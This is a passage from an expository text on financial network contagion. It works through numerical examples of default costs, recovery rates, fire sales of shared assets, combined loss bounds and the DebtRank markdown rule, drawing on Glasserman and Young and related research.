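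## What changes when a failure itself destroys value?

The European limit of 1.75 per cent and the American limit of 25 per cent are both calculated by assuming that a failed firm's remaining assets reach its creditors intact. A real bankruptcy uses up some of them. Lawyers and administrators charge fees, creditors wait for their money, and customers lose services they relied on. Economists call these losses default costs or bankruptcy costs.

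With default costs, losses are no longer conserved. Owners and outside creditors together lose the initial shock plus whatever value the failures destroy, so a link that causes an extra failure increases their total loss.

### A cost proportional to the shortfall

Glasserman and Young add these costs to their model in a simple way. When a node's assets fall 1 short of its debts, a further γ disappears, so its creditors lose 1 + γ. The shortfall of a defaulting node becomes

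sᵢ = (1 + γ)(xᵢ − wᵢ + Σₖ sₖaₖᵢ)

up to a maximum of everything it owes. The second bracket is the shortfall before the cost. This rule makes a bad failure much more expensive than a near miss, which Glasserman and Young consider realistic.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the centre of the five-node star takes a shock of 57. Its net worth absorbs 10, leaving a shortfall of 47, which the default cost raises to 70.5. The centre can then pay less than half of the 140 it owes, so each peripheral node loses slightly more than its buffer of 5 and fails too. All five nodes fail whenever the shock exceeds 10 + 70/(1 + γ), which is about 56.7 here and 80 without default costs.

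In the original star, contagion was much less likely than coincidental failure, but the lower threshold reverses this. With the beta distribution used earlier and q at 10, the centre has a 0.9 per cent chance of bringing down the others, while the chance of all five failing independently is 0.7 per cent. The reversal requires γ above about 0.45, which Glasserman and Young stress is large.

After a shock of 94, owners and outside creditors lose 144 instead of 94. The centre's failure destroys 42, and the failures of the four peripheral nodes destroy 2 each. Only those 8 result from the links, because the centre would have failed even without the links.

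### The extended bound

The proof of the bound needs one change. A loss now grows by a factor of 1 + γ at every failing node before a share of it moves on. Substituting the shortfall equations into one another, as before, gives

total shortfall = (1 + γ) Σᵢ (xᵢ − wᵢ)uᵢ, where uᵢ = 1 + (1 + γ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ

For each unit of loss, a failing node now passes at most (1 + γ)β⁺ to other nodes. If that amount is below 1, the series of onward losses converges and no node's depth exceeds 1/[1 − (1 + γ)β⁺]. The rest of the proof is unchanged and leads to

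R ≤ 1 + (1 + γ)δ̄ / [1 − (1 + γ)β⁺]

With β⁺ at 0.43, default probabilities of 1 per cent and γ at 0.5, the ratio is at most 1.042, as Glasserman and Young report. The formula in their December 2013 text omits the factor 1 + γ from the numerator. Without that factor the bound would be 1.028, but the derivation requires it and their reported figure includes it.

Some of the 4.2 per cent has nothing to do with the network. The formula compares losses in the linked system with the initial shocks alone, although isolated nodes would also fail and incur default costs. If the comparison includes those costs, and counts only the part of each shock that net worth really absorbs, the limit becomes

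R ≤ 1 + δ̄(1 + γ)²β⁺ / [1 − (1 + γ)β⁺]

as long as no failing node loses everything it has. This gives 2.7 per cent, compared with 0.75 per cent when failures cost nothing. The same steps limit what links add to the final losses of owners and outside creditors to 0.9 per cent.

The published form of the bound rises slowly at first and then very steeply, as these values for an average default probability of 1 per cent show.

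| Largest connectivity β⁺ | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | No limit once γ reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1.0175 | 1.021 | 1.042 | 1.33 |
| 0.71 | 1.035 | 1.051 | none | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.09 | none | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.20 | none | none | 0.05 |

A β⁺ of 0.71 corresponds to the highest multiplier that Duarte and Jones found for American firms, 3.5. If that multiplier applied in early 2009, a γ of 0.1 would raise their limit of 25 per cent to 37 per cent, and a γ of 0.2 would raise it to 60 per cent.

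As in the original theorem, a single highly connected node can make the formula overstate how much the system can amplify losses. The broker in the earlier example owes 95 per cent of its debts within the system, where no other connectivity exceeds 0.43. With γ at 0.1, the formula gives no limit, but using the two largest connectivities instead of one limits the ratio to 1.044.

Losses can grow without limit when many nodes are highly connected. In the star with a ring of 550, each peripheral node owes ten elevenths of its debts to its neighbour. With γ at 0.5, a loss grows by 36 per cent at each step round the ring. After a shock of 94 to the centre, the loss keeps growing until the peripheral nodes have nothing left to pay with. Owners and outside creditors then lose 340 of the 350 in outside assets, instead of 94.

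### Costs that begin with a jump

Glasserman and Young's cost starts at zero and rises with the shortfall, but a court case or a frozen payment system may cost a great deal even when a bank is only slightly insolvent. *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network* (Rogers and Veraart, 2013) introduces costs that a failing bank incurs when it has to call in its loans. According to Glasserman and Young's survey, the amount creditors recover in this model drops suddenly at the point of default, then falls linearly as the bank's assets shrink. In the simplest case, creditors receive a fixed fraction r of whatever the bank has left.

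Suppose r is one half. If the centre of the star loses exactly 10, it has 140, pays everyone in full and does not fail. If it loses slightly more, it fails and its creditors receive just under 70. Each peripheral node then loses just over 5 and fails too, and its own creditors recover only half of its assets. The combined loss of owners and outside creditors jumps from 10 to 190. Without the links, it would have jumped to 80.

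Elliott, Golub and Jackson instead assume that each bankruptcy has a fixed cost, a rule Glasserman and Young mention. This also produces a jump, but its size does not depend on how much the failing firm still owns. The table compares these rules in the star, with an illustrative fixed cost of 20 per failure.

| What happens when a node fails | All five fail if the centre loses more than | Final losses after a shock of 94 |
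|---|---|---|
| No default cost | 80 | 94 |
| Creditors recover 90% of its assets | 72.2 | 121 |
| Cost of half its shortfall (γ = 0.5) | 56.7 | 144 |
| Fixed cost of 20 | 60 | 194 |
| Creditors recover 50% of its assets | 10 | 226 |
| Creditors recover nothing | 10 | 350 |

A jump undermines the proof at a particular step. Glasserman and Young can ignore nodes that fail only by contagion, because the buffers of those nodes reduce the total loss. With a recovery rate r, a failing node's shortfall is

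sᵢ = (1 − r)p̄ᵢ + r(xᵢ − wᵢ + Σₖ sₖaₖᵢ)

The term (1 − r)p̄ᵢ is a new loss that depends on the node's total debts, not on how narrowly it failed. A peripheral node in the star owes 55, so at r = 0.5 its failure adds 27.5, while its buffer absorbs only 2.5. Nodes that fail by contagion now increase the total loss, so the total depends on how many fail this way. We can no longer work out that number from individual balance sheets.

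The effect on expected losses can be large. In an example where all five nodes suffer independent losses from the beta distribution used earlier, setting q at about 67 gives the centre a 1 per cent chance of failing directly. If creditors recover half of a failed node's assets, links raise the expected losses of owners and outside creditors by about 18 per cent, whereas the original theorem would limit the increase to 0.7 per cent. If creditors recover 90 per cent, links add almost nothing, because the centre's failure rarely causes another node to fail.

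Glasserman and Young remark that partial recovery gives results similar to theirs, provided that claims on other banks make up a realistic fraction of a bank's assets. The peripheral nodes hold a sixth of their assets in such claims, which is not far from the European averages of 2010. The trouble in the star comes from concentration, since each node has lent twice its net worth to one borrower. A creditor fails as soon as its borrower does if

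(1 − r) × its claim on the borrower > its net worth

Under the Basel cap of 25 per cent, a single failure cannot meet this condition at any recovery rate. Several failures together still could.

### Several outcomes, and reasons for a rescue

Rogers and Veraart find that, with default costs, a network can have many sets of clearing payments. Suppose two banks each have outside assets of 50, owe each other 40 and owe outsiders 45, so that each has a net worth of 5. If both pay in full, both remain solvent. But if both fail and creditors recover only half of each bank's assets, each bank pays about 32.7 of the 85 it owes. Each then receives 15.4 from the other, which brings its assets to 65.4, too little to cover its debts. Both outcomes satisfy the payment equations without any initial shock, so a limit on losses as a multiple of that shock cannot cover the bad outcome.

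There is always a solution in which every bank pays at least as much as in any other. Rogers and Veraart find it by letting banks fail one after another until only solvent banks remain. For the two banks, it is the solution in which both pay in full. With Glasserman and Young's proportional cost, there is only one solution as long as (1 + γ)β⁺ is below 1.

Default costs also give solvent banks a reason to save a failing one, and Rogers and Veraart study when a consortium of banks has the means and incentive to do so. Suppose creditors recover half of a failed node's assets and the centre of the star loses 11, leaving it 1 short. If it fails, the owners of the four peripheral nodes lose their entire combined stake of 20, so a single peripheral node would gain by paying the missing 1 itself. After a shock of 20, the gap is 10. At least three peripheral nodes must then contribute for every contributor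 to gain, and each would prefer that the others pay. After a shock of more than 30, a rescue costs more than the peripheral nodes could save.

Without default costs, a shortfall of 1 at the centre would cost the peripheral nodes only 0.29 in total, because outside creditors would bear the rest, so the peripheral nodes would not pay 1 to prevent it. The same holds under the proportional cost when (1 + γ)β⁺ is below 1. If one bank suffers the shock, the shortfall equation implies that the owners of the other banks together lose at most (1 + γ)β⁺ for each unit it is short, which is less than a rescue would cost them. The condition that keeps losses bounded therefore also removes the other banks' joint incentive to rescue the failing bank.

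### Cascades in large networks without recovery

Some researchers go further and assume that creditors recover nothing. Amini, Cont and Minca, in *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks*, call zero the most realistic recovery rate in the short term, because creditors cannot collect on their claims until liquidation, which can take months. Their theorems hold for any constant recovery rate r. They call a link contagious if the borrower's failure would make the creditor fail, which is the condition given above for a single claim.

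They study random networks with a very large number of banks, in which a small fraction of banks fail at the start. Let μ(j, k) be the share of banks with j borrowers and k creditors inside the network, p(j, k) the share of such banks' claims that are contagious, and λ the average number of creditors per bank. The susceptibility of the network is

q = Σ (jk/λ) μ(j, k) p(j, k)

This is the average number of further banks that each new failure brings down. A bank with many borrowers is more likely to be hit, and one with many creditors passes the damage to more banks, so the two numbers enter as a product. If m is the average number of contagious claims per bank, each initial failure leads to a total of about

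1 + m/(1 − q)

failures. The first failure brings down m banks on average, and each of those starts a chain whose expected length is 1/(1 − q).

If every bank has ten borrowers and ten creditors, and 5 per cent of claims are contagious, both m and q are 0.5 and the number of failures doubles. At 9 per cent it rises tenfold. The formula diverges at 10 per cent, where q reaches 1. Amini and colleagues prove that beyond that point, contagious links connect a positive fraction of all banks so that the failure of any one of them brings down the whole group.

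The average number of links is a poor guide to where this point lies. If 90 per cent of banks have 5 borrowers and 5 creditors, and the other 10 per cent have 55 of each, the average is still ten. But with 5 per cent of claims contagious, q is now 1.6, and a single failure can spread to a large part of the system, whereas the earlier network only doubled a small shock.

To test the formula on a finite network, Amini and colleagues simulated 10,000 banks with links and claims modelled on Brazil's interbank market in June 2007. They let 0.1 per cent of the banks fail at random and varied the minimum capital that every bank held against its interbank claims. The simulated amplification was close to the theoretical value and rose steeply once capital fell below the critical level.

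Their theorem requires the average squared number of links per bank to stay finite as the network grows. In *Managing Default Contagion in Inhomogeneous Financial Networks*, Detering, Meyer-Brandis and colleagues (2018) point out that the Austrian and Brazilian banking systems may violate this condition because a few banks have so many links. They prove that in such networks a small number of failures can start a large cascade, even if contagious links are banned, because a bank with many borrowers can be hit by several failures at once when few banks have failed overall. To address this, they derive a capital rule under which the number of failed borrowers a bank must be able to survive rises with its expected number of borrowers, though less than proportionally. Each bank can calculate its requirement from its own claims.

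When recovery is low, leakage to outside creditors gives little protection against such cascades, because each failure creates a new loss in proportion to the bank's debts, even if only a small loss caused the bank to fail.

### How large are default costs?

In their 2016 survey, Glasserman and Young write that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on the size of these costs and do not agree on how to model them. Three weeks after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, an auction to settle default insurance on its bonds implied a recovery of 8.625 per cent of their face value. Detering and colleagues cite this figure in support of assuming zero recovery.

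That price combines the losses that made Lehman insolvent, the value that the bankruptcy destroyed and buyers' uncertainty about both, so it does not measure the cost of the default alone. A shortfall of 91.4 per 100 of debt is consistent with a γ of 0.5 if Lehman was 61 short when it failed, and with about 8 if it was 10 short. The price also reflects what a creditor could get within weeks, which may be far below what the estate finally pays. It may be the better guide to which creditors fail next, since a bank that needs cash cannot wait for the liquidation, but it probably exaggerates final losses.

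Glasserman and Young describe a γ of 0.5 as quite large. The default cost it implies is large relative to the shortfall but tiny relative to a bank's assets, because banks in their model usually fail by a small margin. One example is a bank with outside leverage of 24.9, the average for the large European banks, and a beta distribution that gives it a 1 per cent probability of failure. When it fails, its shortfall averages 0.85 per cent of its outside assets, so a γ of 0.5 means a default cost of about 0.4 per cent of those assets. The bound at β⁺ = 0.43 disappears at a γ of 1.33, which means a default cost of about 1.1 per cent of outside assets.

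The extended bound therefore gives no limit if bankruptcy consumes even a few per cent of a bank's assets. Losses from contagion might still be small, since creditors with small claims and thick buffers would survive. But without the bound, a supervisor would need to know who had lent how much to whom.

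## What changes when troubled institutions sell the same assets?

A bank can add to the losses of others without failing, even if none of them owe one another anything. When it loses money, its debts become large relative to its net worth, and it may sell assets to repay some of the debt. If few buyers are ready, the sale lowers the price. This reduces the net worth of every other holder of the asset, and some of them must sell in turn. Economists call this a fire sale.

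In their survey, Glasserman and Young give the example of the first week of August 2007, when many hedge funds that traded shares by quantitative rules suffered large losses and some closed. The first shock came from outside the stock market, perhaps from mortgage securities. Some funds needed cash quickly and sold American shares because they were the easiest to sell. The losses spread to other funds because they followed similar strategies, not because the funds had contracts with each other.

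### Two banks with the same asset

Suppose banks A and B each hold 100 of the same asset and nothing else. Each owes 90 to outside creditors, so its net worth is 10. Each keeps its assets at ten times its net worth, and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.02 per cent.

Bank A loses 1 on a bad investment. It now has assets of 99 and a net worth of 9, which supports assets of only 90, so it sells 9 and repays debt. The sale lowers the price by 0.18 per cent. Each bank loses 0.18 on its holding of about 100, so the first unit of loss has caused 0.36 of further loss. Both banks are now above their target, and each sells nine times its new loss. The second round costs them 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13 together, the third 0.05, and the whole series adds up to

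1 + 0.36 + 0.36² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.36) = 1.56

Bank A loses 1.28 and bank B loses 0.28, and neither comes close to default. The calculation is linearised, since it treats each bank as still holding 100 after it has sold some. Accounting for the smaller holdings would lower the total loss slightly.

The factor 0.36 comes from multiplying the 9 units a bank sells per unit of loss by the 200 units the two banks hold and by the price impact of 0.0002 per unit sold. It reaches 1 when each unit sold lowers the price by about 0.056 per cent. Beyond that point, each round of losses is larger than the last, and the loop ends only when the banks have lost their net worth or have nothing left to sell.

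### Why connectivity misses the loss

Neither bank owes the other anything, so β is zero for both. The sharper version of Glasserman and Young's bound then correctly implies that links add nothing to losses. But the theorem assumes that outside assets lose value only from the initial shock, and that assumption is false in a fire sale.

The amplification ratio R does not capture the loss either, because removing the debts between banks leaves the common asset in place. For A and B, R is 1 at any price impact, even one that ruins both of them. To measure the effect of forced selling, one has to compare total losses with the initial shock, which gives a ratio of 1.56.

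Owners and outside creditors also lose more in total than in a default cascade, where their combined loss exactly equals the initial shock. Here it is 56 per cent larger. Little of the extra loss goes to the buyers of the assets. The banks sell about 14 units at a discount of at most 0.28 per cent, so buyers gain no more than 0.04 if the price recovers. Nearly all of the extra loss is a write-down of assets that the banks still hold, and a recovery in the price would reverse it. The loss becomes permanent if the price stays low, or if the write-down makes a bank fail before the price recovers.

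### Prices in the clearing model

Cifuentes, Ferrucci and Shin (2005), in *Liquidity risk and contagion*, add a market price to the Eisenberg–Noe payment equations. Each bank i has liquid assets zᵢ, which always sell at face value, and hᵢ units of an illiquid asset with price q, which is 1 at the start. Its payments are

pᵢ = min( p̄ᵢ , q hᵢ + zᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼaⱼᵢ )

A regulator requires each bank's net worth to be at least a fraction r of its non-cash assets. A bank that falls below this level sells its liquid assets first, then as much of the illiquid asset as it needs to. If no sale is enough, it sells everything. The price of the illiquid asset is q = exp(−αS), where S is the total amount of it that all banks sell and a larger α means a thinner market.

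The solution is a price that triggers just enough forced sales by the banks to produce that same price. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that if the sales forced at each price would never push the price below that level, the system loses only the initial shock. If forced sales would push the price lower over some range of prices, a large enough shock moves the system to a second solution with a lower price and more sales. A system that withstands a small shock may therefore be ruined by a somewhat larger one.

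Their simulations use ten identical banks. Each has 70 of liquid and illiquid assets, claims of 30 on other banks, debts of 30 to other banks, deposits of 63 and a net worth of 7, which is the required 7 per cent. The market for the illiquid assets is so thin that their price would halve if the banks sold all of them. One bank then fails with just enough assets to cover its debts, so its failure alone costs its creditors nothing.

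If none of the banks has liquid assets, the failed bank puts about a tenth of the system's illiquid assets on the market. The price falls by 6.7 per cent, and each surviving bank loses 4.7 of its net worth of 7. With 2.3 left, each can support assets of only 33, so it must sell almost all of its illiquid assets. These sales push the price towards one half, and each survivor would then lose far more than its remaining net worth. If the price were fixed, only the first bank would fail.

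Liquid assets can stop the process, because selling them does not move prices. In the simulations, banks with no debts to one another are safe once liquid assets make up roughly 30 per cent of their holdings outside the interbank market, and banks that owe one another money need somewhat more. Cifuentes and colleagues conclude that a liquidity requirement can be as effective as a capital requirement, and more effective when the market is very thin.

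They use the same mechanism to explain why earlier studies of interbank lending found so little contagion. Those studies held asset prices fixed, and loans between banks are only a small part of most balance sheets. Collateral does not remove the danger, because it can also lose value.

Regulators have sometimes relaxed solvency rules for this reason. For several weeks after the September 2001 attacks, the British authorities suspended a test that required life insurers to withstand a further 25 per cent fall in the market. The case for relaxing such rules is weaker before a crisis, because the rules may also deter firms from taking excessive risks. Cifuentes and colleagues do not model that benefit.

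### A matrix of common holdings

In *Vulnerable Banks*, Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2011) leave out debts between banks and describe the system by what each bank owns. After a loss, each bank in their model returns to a fixed ratio of debt to net worth, as A and B do, by selling some of every asset in proportion to its holdings.

Write κᵢ for bank i's ratio of debt to net worth, mᵢₖ for the share of asset k in its portfolio, hⱼₖ for the amount of asset k that bank j holds, and πₖ for the fraction by which the price of k falls per unit sold. If bank i loses 1, it sells κᵢ in total, of which κᵢmᵢₖ is asset k. That lowers the price of k by κᵢmᵢₖπₖ, and bank j loses this fraction of its holding. Adding up over all assets, one unit of loss at bank i costs bank j

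fᵢⱼ = κᵢ Σₖ mᵢₖ πₖ hⱼₖ

Greenwood and colleagues write the step from one round of returns to the next as the matrix MLM′BA, where M holds the portfolio shares, L the price impacts, B the debt ratios and A the banks' sizes. The numbers fᵢⱼ play the same role as the debt shares aᵢⱼ in a default cascade. For banks A and B, every entry is 0.18, including those for the loss each bank's selling inflicts on itself.

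The two cases differ in their row totals. The shares of a node's debt owed to other nodes add up to β, which cannot exceed 1 because a bank cannot pass on more than it fails to pay. A row of the entries fᵢⱼ can add up to more than 1, because a fall in price affects all the units that banks hold, not just those they sell.

The total effect of one unit of loss at bank i depends only on its own leverage and portfolio and on how much of each asset the banks hold in total. Suppose A and B held two different assets, each with the same price impact of 0.02 per cent. Bank A's selling would then hurt only A, and the total loss would be 1/(1 − 0.18) = 1.22 times the shock. If each bank instead held half of each asset, their holdings would overlap completely, but the total loss would still be 1.22 times the shock. Overlap affects who bears the extra loss but not its size, which depends on how much of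 the asset leveraged institutions hold.

When assets differ, overlap does affect the total loss. Greenwood and colleagues show that if the illiquid assets suffer the larger shocks, it is better to spread them across banks, which can then sell other assets too. If the liquid assets suffer the larger shocks, it is better to keep the illiquid ones in separate banks, so that nobody has to sell them.

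Bank size, which strongly affected default contagion from a single node, has no effect of its own here. Splitting a bank into ten smaller ones with the same mix of assets and the same leverage leaves the total loss unchanged, because together the ten sell exactly what the original bank would have sold.

### How large are the losses?

Greenwood and colleagues applied the model to the same 2011 stress-test data that Glasserman and Young used, keeping all 90 banks. They assumed that the government bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain lost half their value, and that selling €10 billion of any asset lowered its price by 0.1 per cent. The direct loss was €381 billion, or 40.1 per cent of the banks' combined net worth. The first round of forced selling caused further losses equal to 245 per cent of net worth, about six times the direct loss.

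A loss of more than twice the banks' net worth did not occur, and the figure is best read as a measure of how unstable the assumed selling rule is. The calculation applies one price impact, taken from studies of bond markets, to mortgages and company loans as well as bonds. Greenwood and colleagues note that loans may be harder to sell than bonds, which would make the true figure larger. But banks would probably sell their most liquid assets first and could delay recognising losses on the rest, which would make it smaller.

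Their results for different selling rules vary enormously, although the shock is the same.

| Assets that banks can sell | Share of bank assets | Loss from forced selling, % of net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds only | 12% | 23 |
| Also commercial property | 18% | 47 |
| Also mortgages | 41% | 240 |
| Also company loans | 68% | 411 |
| Every asset, in proportion (baseline) | 100% | 285 |

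This comparison uses a baseline of 285 per cent, but the main text of the same 2014 draft gives 245 per cent. With either figure, if banks sell only government bonds, the prices of their other assets do not change and the loss falls by about nine tenths.

Some evidence suggests that investors took this danger into account. Between the end of 2009 and July 2011, European bank shares fell by 28 per cent on average, and banks that were more exposed to others' selling, by the model's measure, fell further. Banks one standard deviation more exposed had returns about 5 percentage points lower. However, the sample has only 49 banks, and exposure alone explains just 9 per cent of the variation in returns.

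Greenwood and colleagues also compare remedies. Capping banks' debt at 15 times their net worth would reduce the losses from selling by 28 per cent, but banks would have to raise €480 billion. Injecting €200 billion into the banks whose sales do the most harm would reduce the losses by 26 per cent. Merging the 20 banks most exposed to the bonds with the 6 that held none would increase the losses by 8 per cent, because the merged bank would sell assets that the unexposed banks would have kept.

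Duarte and Eisenbach (2013), in *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, turned the model into a quarterly index for US bank holding companies from 1999 to 2016. They apply the same shock every quarter, so the index changes only when the banks change. It more than doubled by the end of 2006, peaked in 2008 at three times its 1999 level, and settled at about 40 per cent of that level in 2015. The default-based index of Duarte and Jones, by contrast, stayed close to zero until mid-2007.

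The difference comes largely from the inputs. The fire-sale index uses balance sheets, without the default probabilities that kept the other index low during the boom. It also allows banks to return to their target leverage gradually. Their speed of adjustment was roughly constant until 2006 and then rose by more than half. This speed and the concentration of illiquid assets in banks that were large, highly leveraged or quick to sell together explain 60 per cent of the rise in the index up to its peak.

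A February 2015 version by Duarte and Eisenbach covers assets that broker-dealers finance with repos, which are short-term loans secured by securities. If the prices of all these assets fall by 1 per cent, the resulting fire-sale losses equal 8 per cent of the dealers' net worth on average, and over 12 per cent during the crisis. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics has updated a fire-sale measure for bank holding companies every year since 2018, alongside measures of capital, liquidity and runs.

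Funds with little or no debt can also take part in a fire sale, because investors' withdrawals can force them to sell. *LRISK* (Jourde, Saillard and Van Dijk, 2026) measures this risk for mutual funds from how much investors tend to withdraw from many funds at once and how much the funds' holdings overlap.

### Does forced selling have a bound of its own?

The argument that limits losses from default works for sales as well, with one substitution. Let φᵢ be the total further loss that one unit of loss at bank i causes in the next round:

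φᵢ = κᵢ Σₖ mᵢₖ πₖ Hₖ

where Hₖ is the amount of asset k that all the banks hold together. If φ⁺ is the largest of these values, each round of losses is at most φ⁺ times the one before, so

total losses ≤ initial shock / (1 − φ⁺)

whenever φ⁺ is below 1. The formula resembles the ceiling of 1/(1 − β⁺) on losses from default after a single shock. It also covers banks that sell only after breaching a minimum capital ratio, if κ is the debt ratio at that minimum, because any surplus capital makes their sales smaller.

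The product πₖHₖ is the fraction by which the price of asset k would fall if the banks sold all of it. Since the portfolio shares mᵢₖ add up to 1, φ⁺ is at most the highest debt ratio times the largest such fall. A supervisor could therefore calculate a limit from leverage, total holdings and market depth (how much investors can sell before the price moves), without knowing which bank holds what. The resulting limits on total losses, as multiples of the initial shock, are as follows.

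| Fall in price if banks sold everything | Assets at 10 times net worth | Assets at 23 times net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 2% | 1.22 | 1.79 |
| 4% | 1.56 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 10 | none |

Real banking systems may well be outside the range in which the limit exists. In Greenwood and colleagues' data, a euro of sales by an average bank costs the banks together 30 cents, and typical debt is about 22 times net worth, so φ is between 6 and 7. For the Spanish bank Bankia it is 12. For the formula to give a limit for the whole system, the price impact would have to be less than a twelfth of what they assume. At the price impact they assume, losses stop growing only because banks run out of assets to sell.

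The rarity of default helps limit amplification in Glasserman and Young's bound, but it doesn't help here, because banks that hold their leverage fixed start selling at the first unit of loss. The multiple of 1.56 for A and B therefore applies in ordinary years as well as in crises. Banks with surplus capital would probably wait to sell, so forced selling would also be rare, though still more common than default.

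Price impact is also much less certain than β, which supervisors can read from a balance sheet. It has to be estimated from past sales, and it rises in a crisis, when potential buyers are short of money themselves. The choice of which assets to sell adds further uncertainty. According to *Taking regulation seriously* (Coen, Lepore and Schaanning, 2019), banks that are short of capital relative to total assets prefer to sell liquid assets they hold in small amounts. But *Playing with fire* (Bank Underground, 2020) points out that if the binding rule weights assets by risk, selling risky assets helps more, and those tend to be illiquid.

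Raising new capital greatly weakens the loop. In an example from Greenwood and colleagues, a bank with assets of 10 and net worth of 2 loses 1 and must sell 4. If it raises 0.5 from investors, it needs to sell only 1.5. If A and B replaced half of every loss with new capital, each would sell 4 instead of 9 per unit lost, and total losses would be 1.19 times the shock instead of 1.56. Duarte and Eisenbach assume that banks raise nothing, on the grounds that issuing shares in a crisis is difficult or unattractive.

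### When defaults and sales combine

If banks also owe one another money, a unit of loss at one bank can reach others through prices and through unpaid debts. The two routes add up. Each round of losses is then at most φ⁺ + β⁺ times the previous one, provided that banks which sell assets repay all their creditors in proportion. The limit on total losses, counting unpaid debts between banks, becomes

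initial shock / (1 − φ⁺ − β⁺)

When β⁺ is 0.43 and φ⁺ is 0.36, defaults alone can multiply a shock by at most 1.75 and sales alone by at most 1.56, but together they can multiply it by at most 4.8. If β⁺ and φ⁺ were both 0.5, there would be no limit.

The five-node star shows how the two routes reinforce each other. Suppose the outside assets of all five nodes are units of one asset, a failing node sells all it has left, and solvent nodes sell nothing. If these sales do not affect the price, the centre must lose more than 80 before the peripheral nodes fail. That threshold drops to 67 if each unit sold lowers the price by 0.02 per cent, and to about 31.5 if each lowers it by 0.05 per cent.

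At that last threshold, each peripheral node loses 3.0 because its own assets are worth less. It would lose another 1.5 through the centre's unpaid debt if prices were fixed, and its buffer of 5 could absorb the total of 4.5. But the centre also sells its assets at a lower price and so pays its creditors less. Each peripheral node therefore loses another 0.5, which uses up its buffer.

With a shock of 31, only the centre fails, and owners and outside creditors lose 50. With a shock of 32, all five firms fail and sell 318 units, the price falls by 15.9 per cent, and the loss rises to 82.6. Of that, 50.6 is the discount the buyers received on the assets. If the price later recovered, the buyers would keep this gain, while the five firms would still be bankrupt.

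Sales can also reverse the benefit of spreading loans among more creditors. In one simulation by Cifuentes and colleagues, a bank fails with losses equal to 30 per cent of its assets. If it has one creditor, that creditor fails and sells its assets, but the damage stops there. If it has two to four creditors, none fails at first, but all must sell assets to meet the capital rule. Together they sell more than the single creditor did, and more banks eventually fail. With five or more creditors, each can cover its loss by selling liquid assets. Without price effects, Cifuentes and colleagues could produce such a pattern only when losses were at least four times the failed bank's assets, which they consider implausible.

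In *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, Ritter (2019) models default and forced selling together in large random networks and likewise finds that they can greatly amplify each other. He derives capital requirements sufficient to keep a small initial shock from spreading when both occur. Requirements based on only one of these could leave a system exposed to their combined effect.

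## What changes when losses spread before anyone defaults?

In a fire sale, falling prices spread losses between banks that have not failed. Debts can do this too, although in the Eisenberg–Noe model creditors lose nothing until a borrower defaults. A real creditor would probably react sooner. It might lower the value of its claim on the weakened borrower and take a loss itself, or it might refuse to renew the loan, which leaves the borrower short of cash.

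### Debts that lose value

Banks record many derivatives (contracts whose payments depend on the price of something else) at market value, and a derivative is worth less when the other party becomes less likely to pay. According to the Basel Committee (2011), roughly two thirds of the losses attributed to counterparties' credit risk during the financial crisis came from such revaluations and about one third from actual defaults. Visentin and colleagues cite a British regulator's figure of four fifths for revaluations. The Basel III rules therefore require capital against revaluations, which the Committee estimated would double the total capital required for counterparty risk. Neither share measures how often one bank's revaluation led to another's, because a claim can also lose value for reasons unrelated to the network.

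Glasserman and Young add revaluation to their model through a capital cushion, a margin k by which a node's assets should exceed its debts p̄ᵢ. The debts keep their full value as long as the assets are worth at least (1 + k)p̄ᵢ. Below that level, each unit of assets lost reduces the value of the debts by η. Once the node defaults, the debts lose value one for one with the assets, or faster if default is costly.

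The centre of the star has assets of 150 and debts of 140, so it is exactly at its cushion if k is 1/14. A loss of 5 then lowers the value of its debts by 5η. If η is 0.5, the debts lose 2.5 in value, and each peripheral node, which holds one fourteenth of the claims, loses 0.18. The shock needed to bring down all five nodes falls only from 80 to 75.

Glasserman and Young think the spread of losses before default is probably much more important than chains of default, but they derive no bound for it. Their proof adapts easily if η is at most 1, because a node then passes on no more than it would if its net worth were only its surplus above the cushion. The chance that a shock uses up this surplus therefore replaces the default probability δᵢ in the theorem. If that chance is 20 per cent and β⁺ is 0.43, the limit on the amplification ratio rises from 1.0175 to 1.35. The ceiling of 1.75 for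 any single shock does not change.

Losses are still conserved if the debtor's books also show its debts at their lower value. In the example, the centre's creditors lose 2.5 and its owners lose 2.5 instead of 5.

### DebtRank

Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced a much stronger rule, DebtRank, in 2012. If a borrower loses 10 per cent of its net worth, its lenders mark down their claims on it by 10 per cent. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, derive a version of the method from banks' balance sheets. Let hᵢ(t) be the share of its net worth that bank i has lost by round t. Then

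hᵢ(t+1) = min( 1 , hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ [hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(t−1)] )

where Λᵢⱼ = p̄ⱼᵢ/wᵢ is bank i's claim on bank j divided by bank i's own net worth. The square bracket contains only the loss that j suffered in the latest round, so lenders do not count the same loss again in later rounds. In the 2012 version each bank passed on a loss only once, which understates the damage when losses return through a loop.

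Suppose the centre of the star again loses 5, half its net worth. Each peripheral node marks its claim of 10 down to 5 and so loses its whole net worth, which the model treats as default. Glasserman and Young's rule gave a loss of 0.18 for the same shock. DebtRank is equivalent to their rule with the cushion set to the node's entire net worth and η set to its debts divided by its net worth, which is 14 for the centre. A small loss therefore greatly reduces the value of a borrower's debts when its net worth is small relative to what it owes. DebtRank also assumes that creditors recover nothing once the borrower defaults.

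### When small losses grow

Suppose banks A and B each have a net worth of 10 and a claim of 8 on the other. If A loses 1, a tenth of its net worth, B marks down its claim on A by a tenth, or 0.8. A then marks down its claim on B by 0.64, and so on. The losses add up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the claims are 12 instead of 8, each loss is 20 per cent larger than the one before, and both banks eventually lose all their net worth, whether the initial loss was 1 or 0.001.

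For a whole network, the vector of new losses in each round is Λ times the vector from the round before, as long as no bank has defaulted. The total is therefore

h = (I + Λ + Λ² + …) h(1) = (I − Λ)⁻¹ h(1)

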